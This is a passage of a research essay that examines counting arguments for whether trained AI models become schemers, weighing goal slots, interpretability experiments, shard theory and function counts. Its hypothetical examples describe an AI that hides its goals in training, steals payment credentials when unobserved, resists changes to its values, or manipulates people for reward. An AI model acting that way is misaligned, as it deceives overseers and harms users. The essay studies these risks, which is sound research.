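When N is enormous, almost anything the language model could write will come up, and the choice of plan depends mostly on the classifier's scores. Belrose and Pope predict that the system would then choose plans that exploit the classifier's quirks, such as one in which the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They don't expect it to choose plans to hack its own server or to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery. The classifier learned from old records which features separate safe plans from risky ones, and mentions of checking and cleaning would match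 the safe features better than any plot would.

This planner has a replaceable objective by construction, since an engineer could swap the lawsuit classifier for one that estimates cost and leave the language model alone. But the planner doesn't predict what will happen. The classifier scores the wording of a plan, whereas a goal slot ranks predicted results. If the hospital's system had an accurate simulator and scored each plan by the number of lawsuits over the following ten years, cancelling all surgery would score well because it would reduce lawsuits. The example therefore shows only that a stored objective can be harmless when it grades a plan's wording rather than its consequences.

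Much therefore depends on which of the two kinds training would produce. Belrose and Pope ask why an internal classifier that arose to encourage correct outputs in training would give its highest scores to elaborate, competent plans in situations it never encountered, when the classifiers that engineers train deliberately don't. In a footnote they concede that a real inner optimizer would not work by drawing N random samples. They reply that any process using internal scores to select internal computations would behave similarly, and that its additional biases would only move behaviour further from the stored objective. This argument is strongest when the scores are crude. The more a model's tasks depend on getting real results over many steps, the more a crude score will lower its performance in training.

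### Describing a chess player

Belrose and Pope hold that talk of goals is only a way of grouping patterns of behaviour. Their critics reply with the example of a chess program. One could describe the program with a huge table of behaviours, such as taking a knight with a bishop in one position and castling in another. Saying that it is trying to win is far shorter, and also predicts its moves in positions missing from the table.

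A rejoinder in the forum post *Chess bots do not have goals* is that many different goals look like "trying to win" as long as the program can only make legal chess moves, but only a narrow subset of them would still look like it in the wider world. A program that cares about checkmate on the board would choose the same moves as one that cares about defeating the opponent by any means, including cutting a power cable. According to the post, training has no mechanism for extending the goal beyond the board, and any neurons that dealt with power cables would be wasted.

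That argument is convincing for a program that has only ever seen chess positions. It is weaker for a model that first learns from most of what people have written, can output any text, and is then trained hard never to lose at chess. It is uncertain which goal such a model would have, but it already knows about things outside the game, such as power cables, and its possible actions are not limited to chess moves.

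Neither side's point settles whether a network has a separate slot for its goal. "It is trying to reach A" is a short and accurate description of the grid agent, even though that agent only knows how to move up. Intervening on a network would tell us more. In one variant of chess, the aim is to lose all one's pieces. A strong human player can switch to it within minutes, keeping their knowledge of how the pieces move, and start looking for ways to force captures. If one small edit made a chess network switch in the same way and play the variant well from any position, it would be hard to deny that the network had a slot.

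### A maze network and its cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried an intervention of this kind in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Their network has 3.5 million weights and takes as input an image of a maze with a mouse and a piece of cheese. Other researchers had trained it on 100,000 mazes in which the cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the top right, so reaching the cheese was almost the same as reaching that corner.

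Mini and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere and examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverged. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In many of the others it went towards the corner, and in some it reached neither. Three distances raised the accuracy of predicting whether it would reach the cheese to 82.4%. These were the distance from the corner to the cheese, the distance from the fork to the cheese along the path, and the distance from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. The straight-line distance from the fork mattered even after they allowed for the length of the path. A planner that cared only about how far it had to walk would ignore that distance, so it looks more as though seeing cheese nearby triggers the network to pursue it. The results were mostly the same in more than a dozen other networks trained with the cheese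 in different regions.

Mini and colleagues then looked for where the network represents the cheese's position. About halfway through, the network has 128 "channels", each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that works like a coarse map of the maze. They inspected these and found 11 that are active where the cheese is. They replaced the numbers in those channels with numbers from another maze and checked whether the network's most likely move at the fork changed. It changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both. The 40% is not a success rate, because the cheese can move without changing which way the network ought to turn. The 11% shows that the channels also carry some information besides the cheese's position.

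They could also steer the network by hand. Setting one of the 32,768 numbers at that point in the network, in a single channel, to a high value often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze. They measured this by the average probability, per step, that the network moves directly towards the chosen square. On 13-by-13 mazes with the cheese removed, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 a step, the chance of ten correct steps in a row is about 2.6%, although a mouse that makes a wrong turn may still arrive. Squares far from the route to the top right corner were harder to reach, and the network sometimes ignored the edited spot, as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

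This comes closer to a slot than one might have expected, since nobody designed the network to have one. A tiny edit can redirect the mouse, and when the edit works, the mouse still finds its way through the maze. But whether the edit works depends on where the target is. The researchers also didn't find all the machinery, because moving the cheese itself steered the network better than any of their edits.

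It is also doubtful that the edits changed a goal. The 11 channels record where the cheese is, so editing them gives the network false information about its surroundings. This is like moving the rat's water, not like making the rat want food instead. Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representations of a goal, which is accurate if "goal" means the goal's location. The counting argument depends on a slot that would hold the fact that cheese is the thing to look for.

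Another of their experiments was closer to that. They recorded the network's internal numbers for a maze with cheese and for the same maze without it, and called the difference a cheese vector. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to head for the cheese at the fork, but adding it had no effect. With a similar vector for the top right corner, adding it drew the network to the corner and subtracting it had no effect. If the network stored one adjustable strength for each goal, both adding and subtracting should change its behaviour, unless that strength was already at its limit. They also found that subtracting the cheese vector was often equivalent to hiding the cheese from the network, so this experiment too may have changed what the network perceived.

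"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" concludes that the network has several goals that depend on context, which it represents "in redundant, distributed ways". This complicates counting goals. The same set of weights pursues the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others, so the two goals are not rival candidates for a single place in the network.

### Planning in Sokoban and chess

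Other researchers have looked for the part of a network that plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto marked targets. Planning helps because a careless push can leave a box stuck against a wall. The network learned the game over 250 million moves, on eight-by-eight boards with four boxes. It was model-free, so nobody had given it a world model or a planning procedure.

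They tested for plans with linear probes, which are very simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal numbers. One probe was trained to predict, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. Another did the same for the player's movements. Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers, too few to work out a solution by itself. As a check, the researchers also trained equivalent probes on the picture of the board, and these did far worse.

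When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In one example, the network started with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. They also report that altering these internal plans steers what the network does, and that the plans appeared at the same point in training as the ability to play better with extra time to compute.

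*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes part of the mechanism inside a similar Sokoban network. Certain channels store future pushes, with each channel covering one direction. The connections between those channels encode how each push changes a box's position, which amounts to part of a learned model of the world. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles put negative values into the channels. These values travel back along a route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can form.

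These results weaken the cost argument. Millidge gave model-free networks as an example of agents without a planner, but here such networks developed one because planning helped with the task. Planning should help in Sokoban, since each level is a new arrangement and memorised moves would be of little use.

But the experiments changed the network's plans, not its goal. After the intervention, the network still pushes boxes to targets, by a route that the researchers preferred. It reads the positions of the targets off the board, so moving a target would redirect it, as moving the cheese redirects the maze network. Evidence of a separate goal slot would be a place in the network where one edit changed the goal from "boxes on targets" to, say, "boxes in corners", and the same route-building machinery then solved the new problem on any board.

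An experiment proposed for chess would test whether a network's plans serve a goal. In episode *38.3* of the podcast AXRP (2024), the host, Daniel Filan, discussed look-ahead in a chess network with the researcher Erik Jenner. Filan imagined a puzzle with two ways to force checkmate, one with a knight and one with a rook. He asked whether the network would switch to the rook if researchers altered its internal prediction so that it no longer predicted the knight move. A network that was only completing a familiar pattern might fail, while one that was looking for checkmate should find the other way. Jenner replied that there was not much on this. The Sokoban network's switch to a longer route is similar, but the obstacle there was on the board, not inserted by researchers into the network's predictions.

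### Goals that arrive as input

Some systems have a separate place for the goal because engineers put one there. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the network receives a description of the state it should reach along with its observations. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), researchers moved one such agent's starting position closer to the goal at several points in training. The agent headed for the nearest region that was similar to the goal in its internal representation, even when a shorter path led to the goal itself. When it reached the goal, it often made a detour through that region first.

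Here the agent has an explicit, replaceable goal, but it pursues whatever its representation places near that goal, so the engine partly determines what the goal means in practice. In a preliminary experiment, researchers changed the representation but not the goal, and the agent took different paths that kept to the limits they had imposed. This supports part of what Belrose and Pope say about the hospital planner, with evidence from a trained system. It also raises a problem for the idea that a goal can stay the same while the engine improves. The goal is written in the engine's concepts, so if those change, the same entry may refer to something else. People offer some reassurance, since students who learn that matter is mostly empty space still want the same food.

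Language models take goals as input too. A user can ask the coding assistant for short code and then for fast code, and the assistant changes its aim without losing its skill. This ability carries over to new contexts. For example, a commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* noted that assistants follow instructions in other languages even when their instruction training was in English. A prompt therefore meets all three tests fairly well.

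The counting argument is about whatever makes an assistant follow its prompt, not about the goal stated in the prompt. An assistant that wants gold coins and one that wants working code both write short code when asked. Prompting shows that a network can work towards many ends on request, which makes it more plausible that the same ability could serve a hidden end. But it doesn't show that such an end exists or that it is stored in one place.

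Researchers can also add a vector to a language model's internal numbers as it runs, much as in the maze experiments. Mini and colleagues cite three earlier papers on steering language models this way. A vector that makes a model's answers more truthful or cheerful changes a style or tendency. It would count as replacing a goal only if the model started planning for something new. For instance, if an edit made the coding assistant prefer short code, the assistant should look for short solutions in unfamiliar programming languages, accept slower programs to get them, and still write code that runs.

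A schemer would be harder to test. While it is hiding its goal, replacing gold coins with stamps in its goal slot would change almost nothing that researchers could see. The edit would show up only when the model believed it was free to act, so researchers would have to convince it that it was. Alternatively, they could read the goal directly from the network's internal numbers. Belrose and Pope dismiss hidden goals of this kind as "unfalsifiable speculation". That objection is reasonable if researchers can only watch behaviour in training, but it would no longer hold if they learned to read goals directly.

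## Counting sets of habits when there is no single goal

People describe a network by its goals whether or not it has a goal slot. "The assistant wants to write working code" might be shorthand for hundreds of learned habits, such as running the tests before replying, matching the style of the surrounding file and apologising when a user complains. If a model is only a collection of such habits, each possible goal is just a summary of a set of habits, and the sets are what should be counted.

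### Goals as summaries of behaviour

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope argue for what they call goal reductionism, the view that behaviour comes first and people attribute goals to it afterwards. An AI that became self-aware might also attribute goals to itself, but they think its behaviour would still have come first.

Belrose and Pope defend the view with a puzzle that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about evolution. Where almost every small dark speck in the air is a fly, a frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at black dots eat equally well, so natural selection cannot favour one aim over the other. Fodor treated this as an objection to the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope follow the philosopher Alex Rosenberg in replying that there is no precise fact about which one the frog is aiming at. They argue that evolution only had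 to produce frogs that catch food in the situations frogs meet, and that training likewise only has to produce a system that behaves well in the situations it is likely to encounter.

This reply depends on those situations staying the same. If somebody flicks small black pellets past the frog, some black dots are no longer flies, and the frog may swallow a pellet whether or not anyone says it "wanted" black dots. A coding assistant that first receives payment credentials after release could be in a similar position.

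Belrose and Pope also think their view makes an AI's goals easy to predict, because gradient descent shapes nearly all AIs to imitate some body of data. They argue that if the data show somebody pursuing a goal, the model's outputs will look like the pursuit of a similar goal. They extend this to reinforcement learning, which they see as a generalised form of imitation that steers the model away from attempts that scored worse than expected. They concede that training data can show contradictory goals, and that it is an open question which patterns would prevail in unfamiliar situations or over long periods of autonomous work. The argument is less reassuring for reinforcement learning than for imitating data, because in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts, including any that fooled the scoring rule.

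### Shard theory

Pope had earlier developed a related view with the AI researcher Alex Turner. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises it for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher. Pope and Turner propose that human values are "shards", meaning influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. For example, when someone tells a joke and a friend smiles, the smile triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke. After many such events, the person has a friendship shard that influences their decisions when friends are nearby or come to mind.

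The theory also covers artificial networks. In an online encyclopedia entry, Udell, Noosphere89 and others define shards as "contextually activated, behavior-steering computations". Pope and Turner picture shards bidding for plans when several are active at once. A request to fix a failing test might activate one shard that favours passing tests, one that favours short code and one that favours pleasing the user. Each makes the model more likely to choose the kind of plan that has led to what that shard favours in the past.

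Shard theory and goal reductionism both reject the idea that a network has a single goal slot, but they disagree about what it contains instead. For a reductionist, "it wants to please the user" is a description that fits the behaviour more or less well, whereas a shard is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Researchers could look for a user-pleasing shard and weaken it to see whether the flattery stops, or they could find that no such shard exists even though the description fits. A shard can also plan, so somebody with a friendship shard might spend weeks organising a party. Shard theory therefore allows one network to have several real goals, and one of them could be long-term.

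Belrose and Pope would predict a model's behaviour from the behaviour shown in its training data, whereas a shard theorist would also ask which computations were active in the network when reward arrived. Under both views, though, the things to count are combinations rather than single goals.

### Twenty contexts with four habits each

Suppose the coding assistant's work falls into 20 contexts, such as writing tests, handling passwords and reporting its own mistakes. In each context, training could produce any of four habits, one of which the trainers intended. All four earn the same reward because they differ only on inputs that training never included. For example, the assistant might report all its mistakes, only those that the tests reveal, only those that the user asks about, or only those that are easy to fix. Training could not distinguish these habits if every mistake in training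 was easy to fix, revealed by the tests and asked about by the user.

If the contexts are independent, there are 4^20 possible sets of habits, or about 1.1 trillion. Only one has the intended habit in every context. Suppose 1,000 long-term goals would result in scheming, and each leads to a different full set of habits. Schemers then account for 1,000 of the 1.1 trillion sets, or about one in a billion.

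Nearly all the other sets are mixtures. On average, a set has the intended habit in five of the 20 contexts, and only about four sets in a million have it in 15 or more. A typical assistant might hide some of its mistakes, handle passwords properly and write tests that check too little, with no plan connecting these faults. If every set is equally likely, scattered misbehaviour is therefore typical, and schemers and fully aligned models are both very rare.

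Schemers still outnumber the aligned solution by 1,000 to one. The mixtures reduce the share of both without changing that ratio, so if something eliminated the mixtures, the original counting argument would apply again.

The result also depends on how many habits a scheming goal determines. A power-seeking model has no obvious reason to format its comments in any particular way. Its goal might determine its habits only where power or oversight is at stake, leaving its other habits free to vary.

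| Contexts in which a scheming goal dictates the habit | Sets that fit one of the 1,000 scheming goals | Sets with the intended habit in all of those contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1.1 billion | 1 in 1.1 trillion |
| 10 | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 6 | about 1 in 4 | about 1 in 4,000 |

These figures assume that every goal dictates different habits. But a model that wants gold coins and one that wants stamps would both have reason to acquire money and avoid being switched off, so many scheming goals may dictate the same habits. That would reduce the number of scheming sets.

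The four habits in each context may also not be equally likely. If training produces the intended habit 95% of the time in each context, independently, then about 36% of models have it in all 20. Suppose the other three habits split the remaining 5% equally. Then 1,000 kinds of schemer, each with a goal that dictates an unintended habit in every context, have a combined probability below one in 10^30. A moderate preference in each context has this large an effect because the probabilities multiply across 20 contexts.

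### Habits that depend on one another

These calculations assume that the habit in one context has no effect on the habit in another. In a real network, many tasks use the same weights. Suppose the 20 contexts fall into four groups of five, and the contexts in each group share so many weights that the habit in one determines the habits in the other four. Only 4^4, or 256, sets remain, and the chance of getting the intended habit everywhere rises from one in 1.1 trillion to one in 256. The 1,000 scheming goals can no longer each correspond to a different set, because only 255 unintended sets are left.

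Training may also reward coherence directly. An assistant on a month-long project that tries to make the code short on some days and fast on others will keep undoing its own work. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argued that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. In the discussion of the essay, one commenter agreed that incoherent AIs would struggle to take over the world, but thought they would also struggle to compete in the marketplace and possibly in training.

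In the example, mixtures outnumber the 1,001 fully consistent sets by about 2^30 to one. Training would have to favour each consistent set over each mixture by that factor to make the two groups equally likely. That is only 30 halvings, and Carlsmith's illustration of a large training run supposed that a single step of gradient descent might achieve one halving. However, rewarding coherence within each project does not necessarily reward having the same long-term goal in all of them, because an assistant could finish every project in an orderly way and still care about different things in each.

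### Arithmetic by many small rules

A language model can build one skill, such as arithmetic, out of many heuristics. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues gave problems such as "226 − 68 =" to Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3. They then replaced the output of one part of the network with its output from a different problem to see how much the answer changed. In the smaller Llama model, the parts they identified this way accounted for 96% of the network's performance. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for correct answers.

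Many of these neurons followed simple rules. One was most active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of numbers in that range. Other rules depended on only one of the two numbers, for example on whether the first was even. Each rule has a small effect, and together they make 158 the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues drew up a list of rule types and matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one.

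To test whether the rules mattered, they disabled all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Even where the rule applied, accuracy didn't fall to zero, partly because other rules still supported the right answer. They also examined Pythia at several points during training. Disabling the 25 most relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every point, so they found no sign that the model had first learned a different method.

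Nikankin and colleagues chose the rule types themselves, and they warn that people tend to impose their own categories on a network. The models also read a number such as 226 as a single symbol, which makes it hard for them to use the digit-by-digit methods taught in schools. A model that reads one digit at a time might work differently.

This is good evidence that a simple description such as "it can subtract" may cover a messy mechanism. It is weaker evidence about goals, because solving a subtraction problem does not require a model to pursue anything over time. It also counts against treating habits as independent. About 45% of the neurons important for each of the four operations mattered only for that operation, so more than half mattered for at least one other. Training had also coordinated the varied rules well enough to produce one correct answer, and it could coordinate a large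 set of habits toward a long-term goal in the same way.

### The consistency of stated preferences

If a model were a random mixture of habits, its preferences should contradict one another. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues looked for such contradictions in 23 language models. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, then repeatedly showed each model two descriptions and asked which event it preferred.

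One sign of inconsistency is a cycle, in which a model prefers a parrot to a holiday, a holiday to a bicycle and a bicycle to a parrot. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of groups of three, but the rate was below 1% in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a score to each event, which they call its utility, and checked how well the scores predicted the choices. The predictions were more accurate for larger models.

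These results make a random mixture implausible, at least for stated preferences. But a model could rank 500 sentences consistently without planning to bring any of the events about, for instance by reproducing attitudes common in its training text. Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utilities predict a model's answers to open questions, such as which painting it would save from a fire. The largest models chose the option with the highest utility just over 60% of the time, so the scores are an imperfect guide even to what a model says in another format. The method also hides one kind of inconsistency because it averages over the order of the two options, so a model that always answers "A" appears indifferent.

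Some findings bear on scheming more directly. Larger models gave lower ratings than smaller models to futures in which their strongest preferences were reversed, an attitude that would give a schemer a reason to protect its goal. They also tended to give lower ratings to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power. Mazeika and colleagues say the first finding does not show that present models resist changes to their values. A successful schemer would in any case give the answers its trainers wanted to hear.

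The larger models also had more similar utilities, even when they came from different developers. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data caused this. If training gave each of many coherent goals an equal chance, separately trained models should have ended up with very different preferences. The resemblance suggests that something in training selects a narrow range of preferences, though it may only narrow what the models say.

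### Whether capable models fail consistently

Another way to look for a unified goal is to check whether a model keeps making the same mistake. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same questions many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into bias, the error in the model's average answer, and variance, the scatter of its answers around that average. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer to 1 for a model whose errors are all scatter.

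Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI risk. Incoherence rose when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, although accuracy was similar.

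The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew. Hägele and colleagues suggest that the networks learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

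They conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That is close to the scattered misbehaviour in the 20-context example, but their measure supports the conclusion less well than it first appears. On the software tasks, they compared the unit tests a model's code passed with a perfect record. If the code passes a particular test in a fraction p of attempts, the total error on that test is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the incoherence, which is the variance divided by the total error, is p. A test that the code passes nine times in ten has an incoherence of 90%, and one that it always fails has an incoherence of zero. A schemer that sabotaged a tenth of its work at random would therefore look highly incoherent, while a model with no goals but one fixed misunderstanding would look perfectly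 coherent.

RobertM argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) that the paper's technical definition of "incoherent" is uninteresting, and that the paper and its publicity confuse it with the word's ordinary meaning. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not settle the conclusion. One commenter on RobertM's post defended a looser sense in which capability need not bring coherence, since Google is more capable than when it had fewer than ten employees but less well coordinated. Another commenter responded to the general argument by saying that the AI industry explicitly wants long-term coherence, so the current level may not last.

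Hägele and colleagues also make their own counting argument. They say that systems that optimize a fixed objective have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems (processes whose next state follows from their present one), meaning that their share of the whole is zero. They infer that AIs will not become optimizers without considerable effort. But systems that write working code are also a tiny fraction of all possible systems, and developers put considerable effort into finding them.

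They add an important exception. They believe their tasks rewarded more or less what the trainers wanted, but they worry that if the reward itself is wrong, consistent errors would come to dominate as models improve, because a capable model would reliably do what earned the reward.

### Which motivations training favours

An alternative to counting motivations is to ask which ones would cause training to keep them. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a "behavioral selection model" for this in 2025, and *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* later restated it. The model concerns "cognitive patterns", meaning whatever inside a network drives its behaviour. A pattern is more likely to survive if the actions it causes in training give it influence after release. For example, gradient descent weakens a pattern that makes the assistant ignore its reviewers, because that lowers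 the score, and strengthens one that makes it satisfy them.

Several motivations do well by this standard:

- Fitness-seekers want influence after release, or something closely tied to it such as reward, for its own sake.
- Schemers want that influence only as a means to a long-term goal.
- Kludges pursue a collection of substitutes that happened to go with success in training, such as writing in the answers to known test cases or flattering the user.

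Nearly all the sets in the 20-context example are kludges. The example assumes that the intended habit always scores as high as its rivals. If reviewers reward flattery more than accuracy in even one context, the fully intended set no longer gets the top score, and strong selection would remove it. So the behavioral selection model gives a reason to expect certain unintended habits, regardless of how many sets contain them.

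The best examples of fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges all behave identically in training, so any difference in their probability has to come from something else, such as how many networks implement each or which is easier for gradient descent to reach. The differences between them matter a great deal after release, though. The restatement's example is models that cheat on their tasks to get more reward. A capable model that seeks reward has a reason to find inventive ways of getting it, perhaps by manipulating people. A kludge whose habits only fit the training tasks is unlikely to pursue unfamiliar strategies competently.

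The restatement's author also says it leaves out a major factor, that a model may reflect on its own motivations and change them, and thinks this "might be the dominant cause of AI motivations". Suppose that in one of its 20 contexts the assistant thinks about its own aims, and that its habit there leads it to revise its habits in the other 19. The outcome then depends mainly on which of four habits it has in that one context, so a trillion combinations reduce to four starting points. Some sceptics of shard theory expect something similar without deliberate reflection, with one planning shard taking over or several merging into a single planner.

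Humans are evidence that reflection can change motives without making them fully consistent. Someone who starts calling themselves a vegetarian to describe what they already eat may then order differently for years, while keeping many habits that conflict with their other principles. The restatement also compares AIs with humans, arguing that culture explains much of human motivation that evolutionary selection does not. Its author expects the same of AIs once they are stable enough, but says that current ones tend to "fall apart in very long contexts". With better memory, communication between copies and learning after release, AIs' motivations could keep changing during use, and a count of the models that training can produce would not include those changes.

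## Counting input-output functions

Counting goals or habits requires deciding when two of them are the same, and there is no agreed rule for that. Functions mostly avoid this problem, because two models have the same function only if every row of their input-output tables matches. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* begins its main objection by calculating how many functions there are.

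### The functions that fit the training data

Suppose a model has T possible inputs and K possible outputs. Training includes m of the inputs, and each of those has one right answer. A function fits the training data if it gives the right answer to all m of them. This settles m rows of the table, but each of the other T − m rows can hold any of the K outputs. The number of fitting functions is therefore

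K^(T − m).

With five inputs, three possible outputs and training examples covering three of the inputs, 3^2 = 9 functions fit the training data. Adding a sixth input that never appears in training raises the number to 27, because each of the nine functions can be extended with any of the three outputs. In general, with K possible outputs, each additional unseen input multiplies the number by K, and each training example for a previously unseen input divides it by K.

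Belrose and Pope count the functions that fit the training data in an experiment from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), in which a network learned to add two four-digit numbers. Counting 0000 as a four-digit number, there are 100 million possible problems, and the answer can be any of the 19,999 numbers from 0 to 19,998. Belrose and Pope say the training set had 992 problems. About 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 functions get all 992 right. That number has roughly 430 million digits, and it would be only about 4,300 digits longer without the training examples. Listing every answer given by one of these functions would take about 179 megabytes.

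Nearly all the functions that fit the training data are useless for addition. For any unseen problem, each of the 19,999 possible answers appears in the same number of fitting functions. A typical fitting function therefore gets about 5,000 of the nearly 100 million remaining problems right, which is no better than guessing. The proportion that gets more than half of them right is roughly one in 10^185,000,000, which was too small for Belrose and Pope's software to compute.

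Networks can learn to add from examples, which they would never do if training were equally likely to produce each function that fits those examples. Caballero and colleagues place a sharp change in performance at about 415 training examples, but the function count doesn't change in any special way at that point. Whether the network has seen 400 problems or 50 million, nearly all the functions that fit them perform at about chance on the rest.

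If every input-output function is equally probable, a model's outputs on different inputs are independent. From seeing it answer 2,314 + 1,905 with 4,219, we would learn nothing about how it answers 2,314 + 1,906. Treating the functions as equally probable therefore amounts to assuming that training has no influence on what a model does with new inputs.

Counting functions has misled researchers before. Belrose and Pope say that before deep learning, researchers commonly assumed that a model with more parameters than training examples would fit the examples and fail on new inputs. They cite a 2006 textbook, which illustrates the worry by noting that infinitely many curves pass through any few data points and almost all of them are badly wrong elsewhere. By the same reasoning, wider networks should do worse on new inputs because they can express more functions. Belrose and Pope report that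 wider networks usually do better and never do worse, as long as developers adjust the starting weights and the size of the training steps to the width.

This is strong evidence against giving every function an equal share. It doesn't rule out a count that gives functions unequal shares, for example because some functions can be implemented by many more programs than others.

### Schemers among the fitting functions

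An invented example shows what the function count implies about scheming. Suppose that 1,000 of the coding assistant's possible inputs never came up in training. Of these, 990 are ordinary requests, and in the other ten the assistant holds payment credentials and has good evidence that nobody is watching. Each input has ten possible outputs. On an ordinary request, one output is good code and nine are useless. On each of the ten chances to steal, one output is honest work, two take money in different ways, and seven are useless.

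There are 10^1,000 functions that fit the training data. Only one of them, the aligned function, does honest work on all 1,000 unseen inputs. A schemer's function differs from it only at the ten chances to steal, where it can be honest or steal in either of two ways. That gives 3^10 combinations, and all but one include at least one theft, so there are 59,048 scheming functions. The aligned and scheming functions together make up only about one in 10^995 of the functions that fit. The rest produce useless output on at least one input, and most of them do so on about nine requests in ten.

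About 89% of the fitting functions take money at least once. They do this because their outputs are random, which is also why they write useless code. No plan connects the thefts. Counting functions that do something harmful therefore gives a very high figure, while counting schemers gives one close to zero.

This count predicts scheming only if one sets aside the functions that produce useless output. One reply to Belrose and Pope's essay made a reasonable argument for doing so. People who worry about powerful AI already assume that training has produced a competent model, so it doesn't matter how rare competence is among all possible functions. Among the competent functions, schemers outnumber the aligned one by 59,048 to 1.

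But this ratio predicts scheming only if every competent function is equally likely, and that assumption has the same weakness as before. It makes the ten chances to steal independent of one another and of the 990 ordinary requests, so an assistant that had done honest work on every input so far would still steal two times out of three at the next chance. The same assumption failed badly to describe how networks learn addition, so anyone who relies on it here needs a reason to think it works better for competent functions.

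Networks' success at addition, however, is only weak evidence that they will be honest. Researchers usually test a network on new inputs of the same kind as those in training, and a schemer would pass such a test. Good performance on ordinary new requests rules out the functions that produce useless output, but none of the 59,049 competent ones. Belrose and Pope add that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalise "the way humans want". In the discussion of the essay, a critic replied that people have become good at predicting how networks will generalise, and that when a network does the wrong thing, they collect more varied data and try again.

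A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* described an experiment by Langosco and colleagues that involved a choice between functions that agree in training. They trained a network on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and it learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. Putting the coin in random places in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed this. The commenter noted that astronomically many strange functions would match those few extra episodes and still fail elsewhere, but the network learned to look for the coin. Counting functions would not have led anyone to expect either the original failure or how easy it was to fix.

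A similar fix for scheming would be to include chances to steal in training. In the invented example, including one such chance, with honest work as the right answer, would reduce the number of scheming functions from 59,048 to 19,682. Including all ten would leave none. A function always gives the same output for the same input, so honest behaviour on a staged chance guarantees honest behaviour on an identical real one. But some real chances may come with evidence that trainers can't fake, such as signs that the developers have actually lost control of their systems. A schemer's function could differ from the aligned one only on those inputs.

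### Differences that do not show in a function

The 59,048 scheming functions in the example differ in when and how the assistant steals, but they don't specify why it steals. Suppose two assistants would steal money on the same occasions and in the same way, but one would spend it on gold coins and the other on stamps. They have the same function because the table in the example ends with the theft. A longer table, with rows for what happens after the theft, would give them different functions.

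This weakens the link between the function count and the original argument for scheming, which starts from the very wide range of goals a schemer could have. If a thousand different goals would all lead a model to take the money at every chance, and in the same way, they add only one function to the count. The example has many scheming functions because there are many chances to steal and many ways to do it.

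Whether two aims count as one input-output function or two can depend on what one treats as an input. Fodor's frog snaps at small dark specks that are nearly always flies. If its input is just the image on its retina, a fly and a black pellet that produce the same image are the same input, so a frog that aims at flies has the same function as one that aims at black dots. A frog that eats a pellet has made a mistake if it aims at flies, but the two aims never produce different behaviour. If the input also includes smell, the two functions can differ, because a frog that aims at flies might ignore a speck that smells of rubber. Fodor's list of alternative aims also included things that smell rather like flies, and distinguishing that aim from aiming at flies would require yet another input.

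Belrose and Pope claim that a goal can't change without some possible change in behaviour. They argue in a footnote that a change of goal without one would have "zero practical consequences". They add that this isn't an airtight argument for treating behaviour as more basic than goals, because someone might instead reduce goals directly to brain states.

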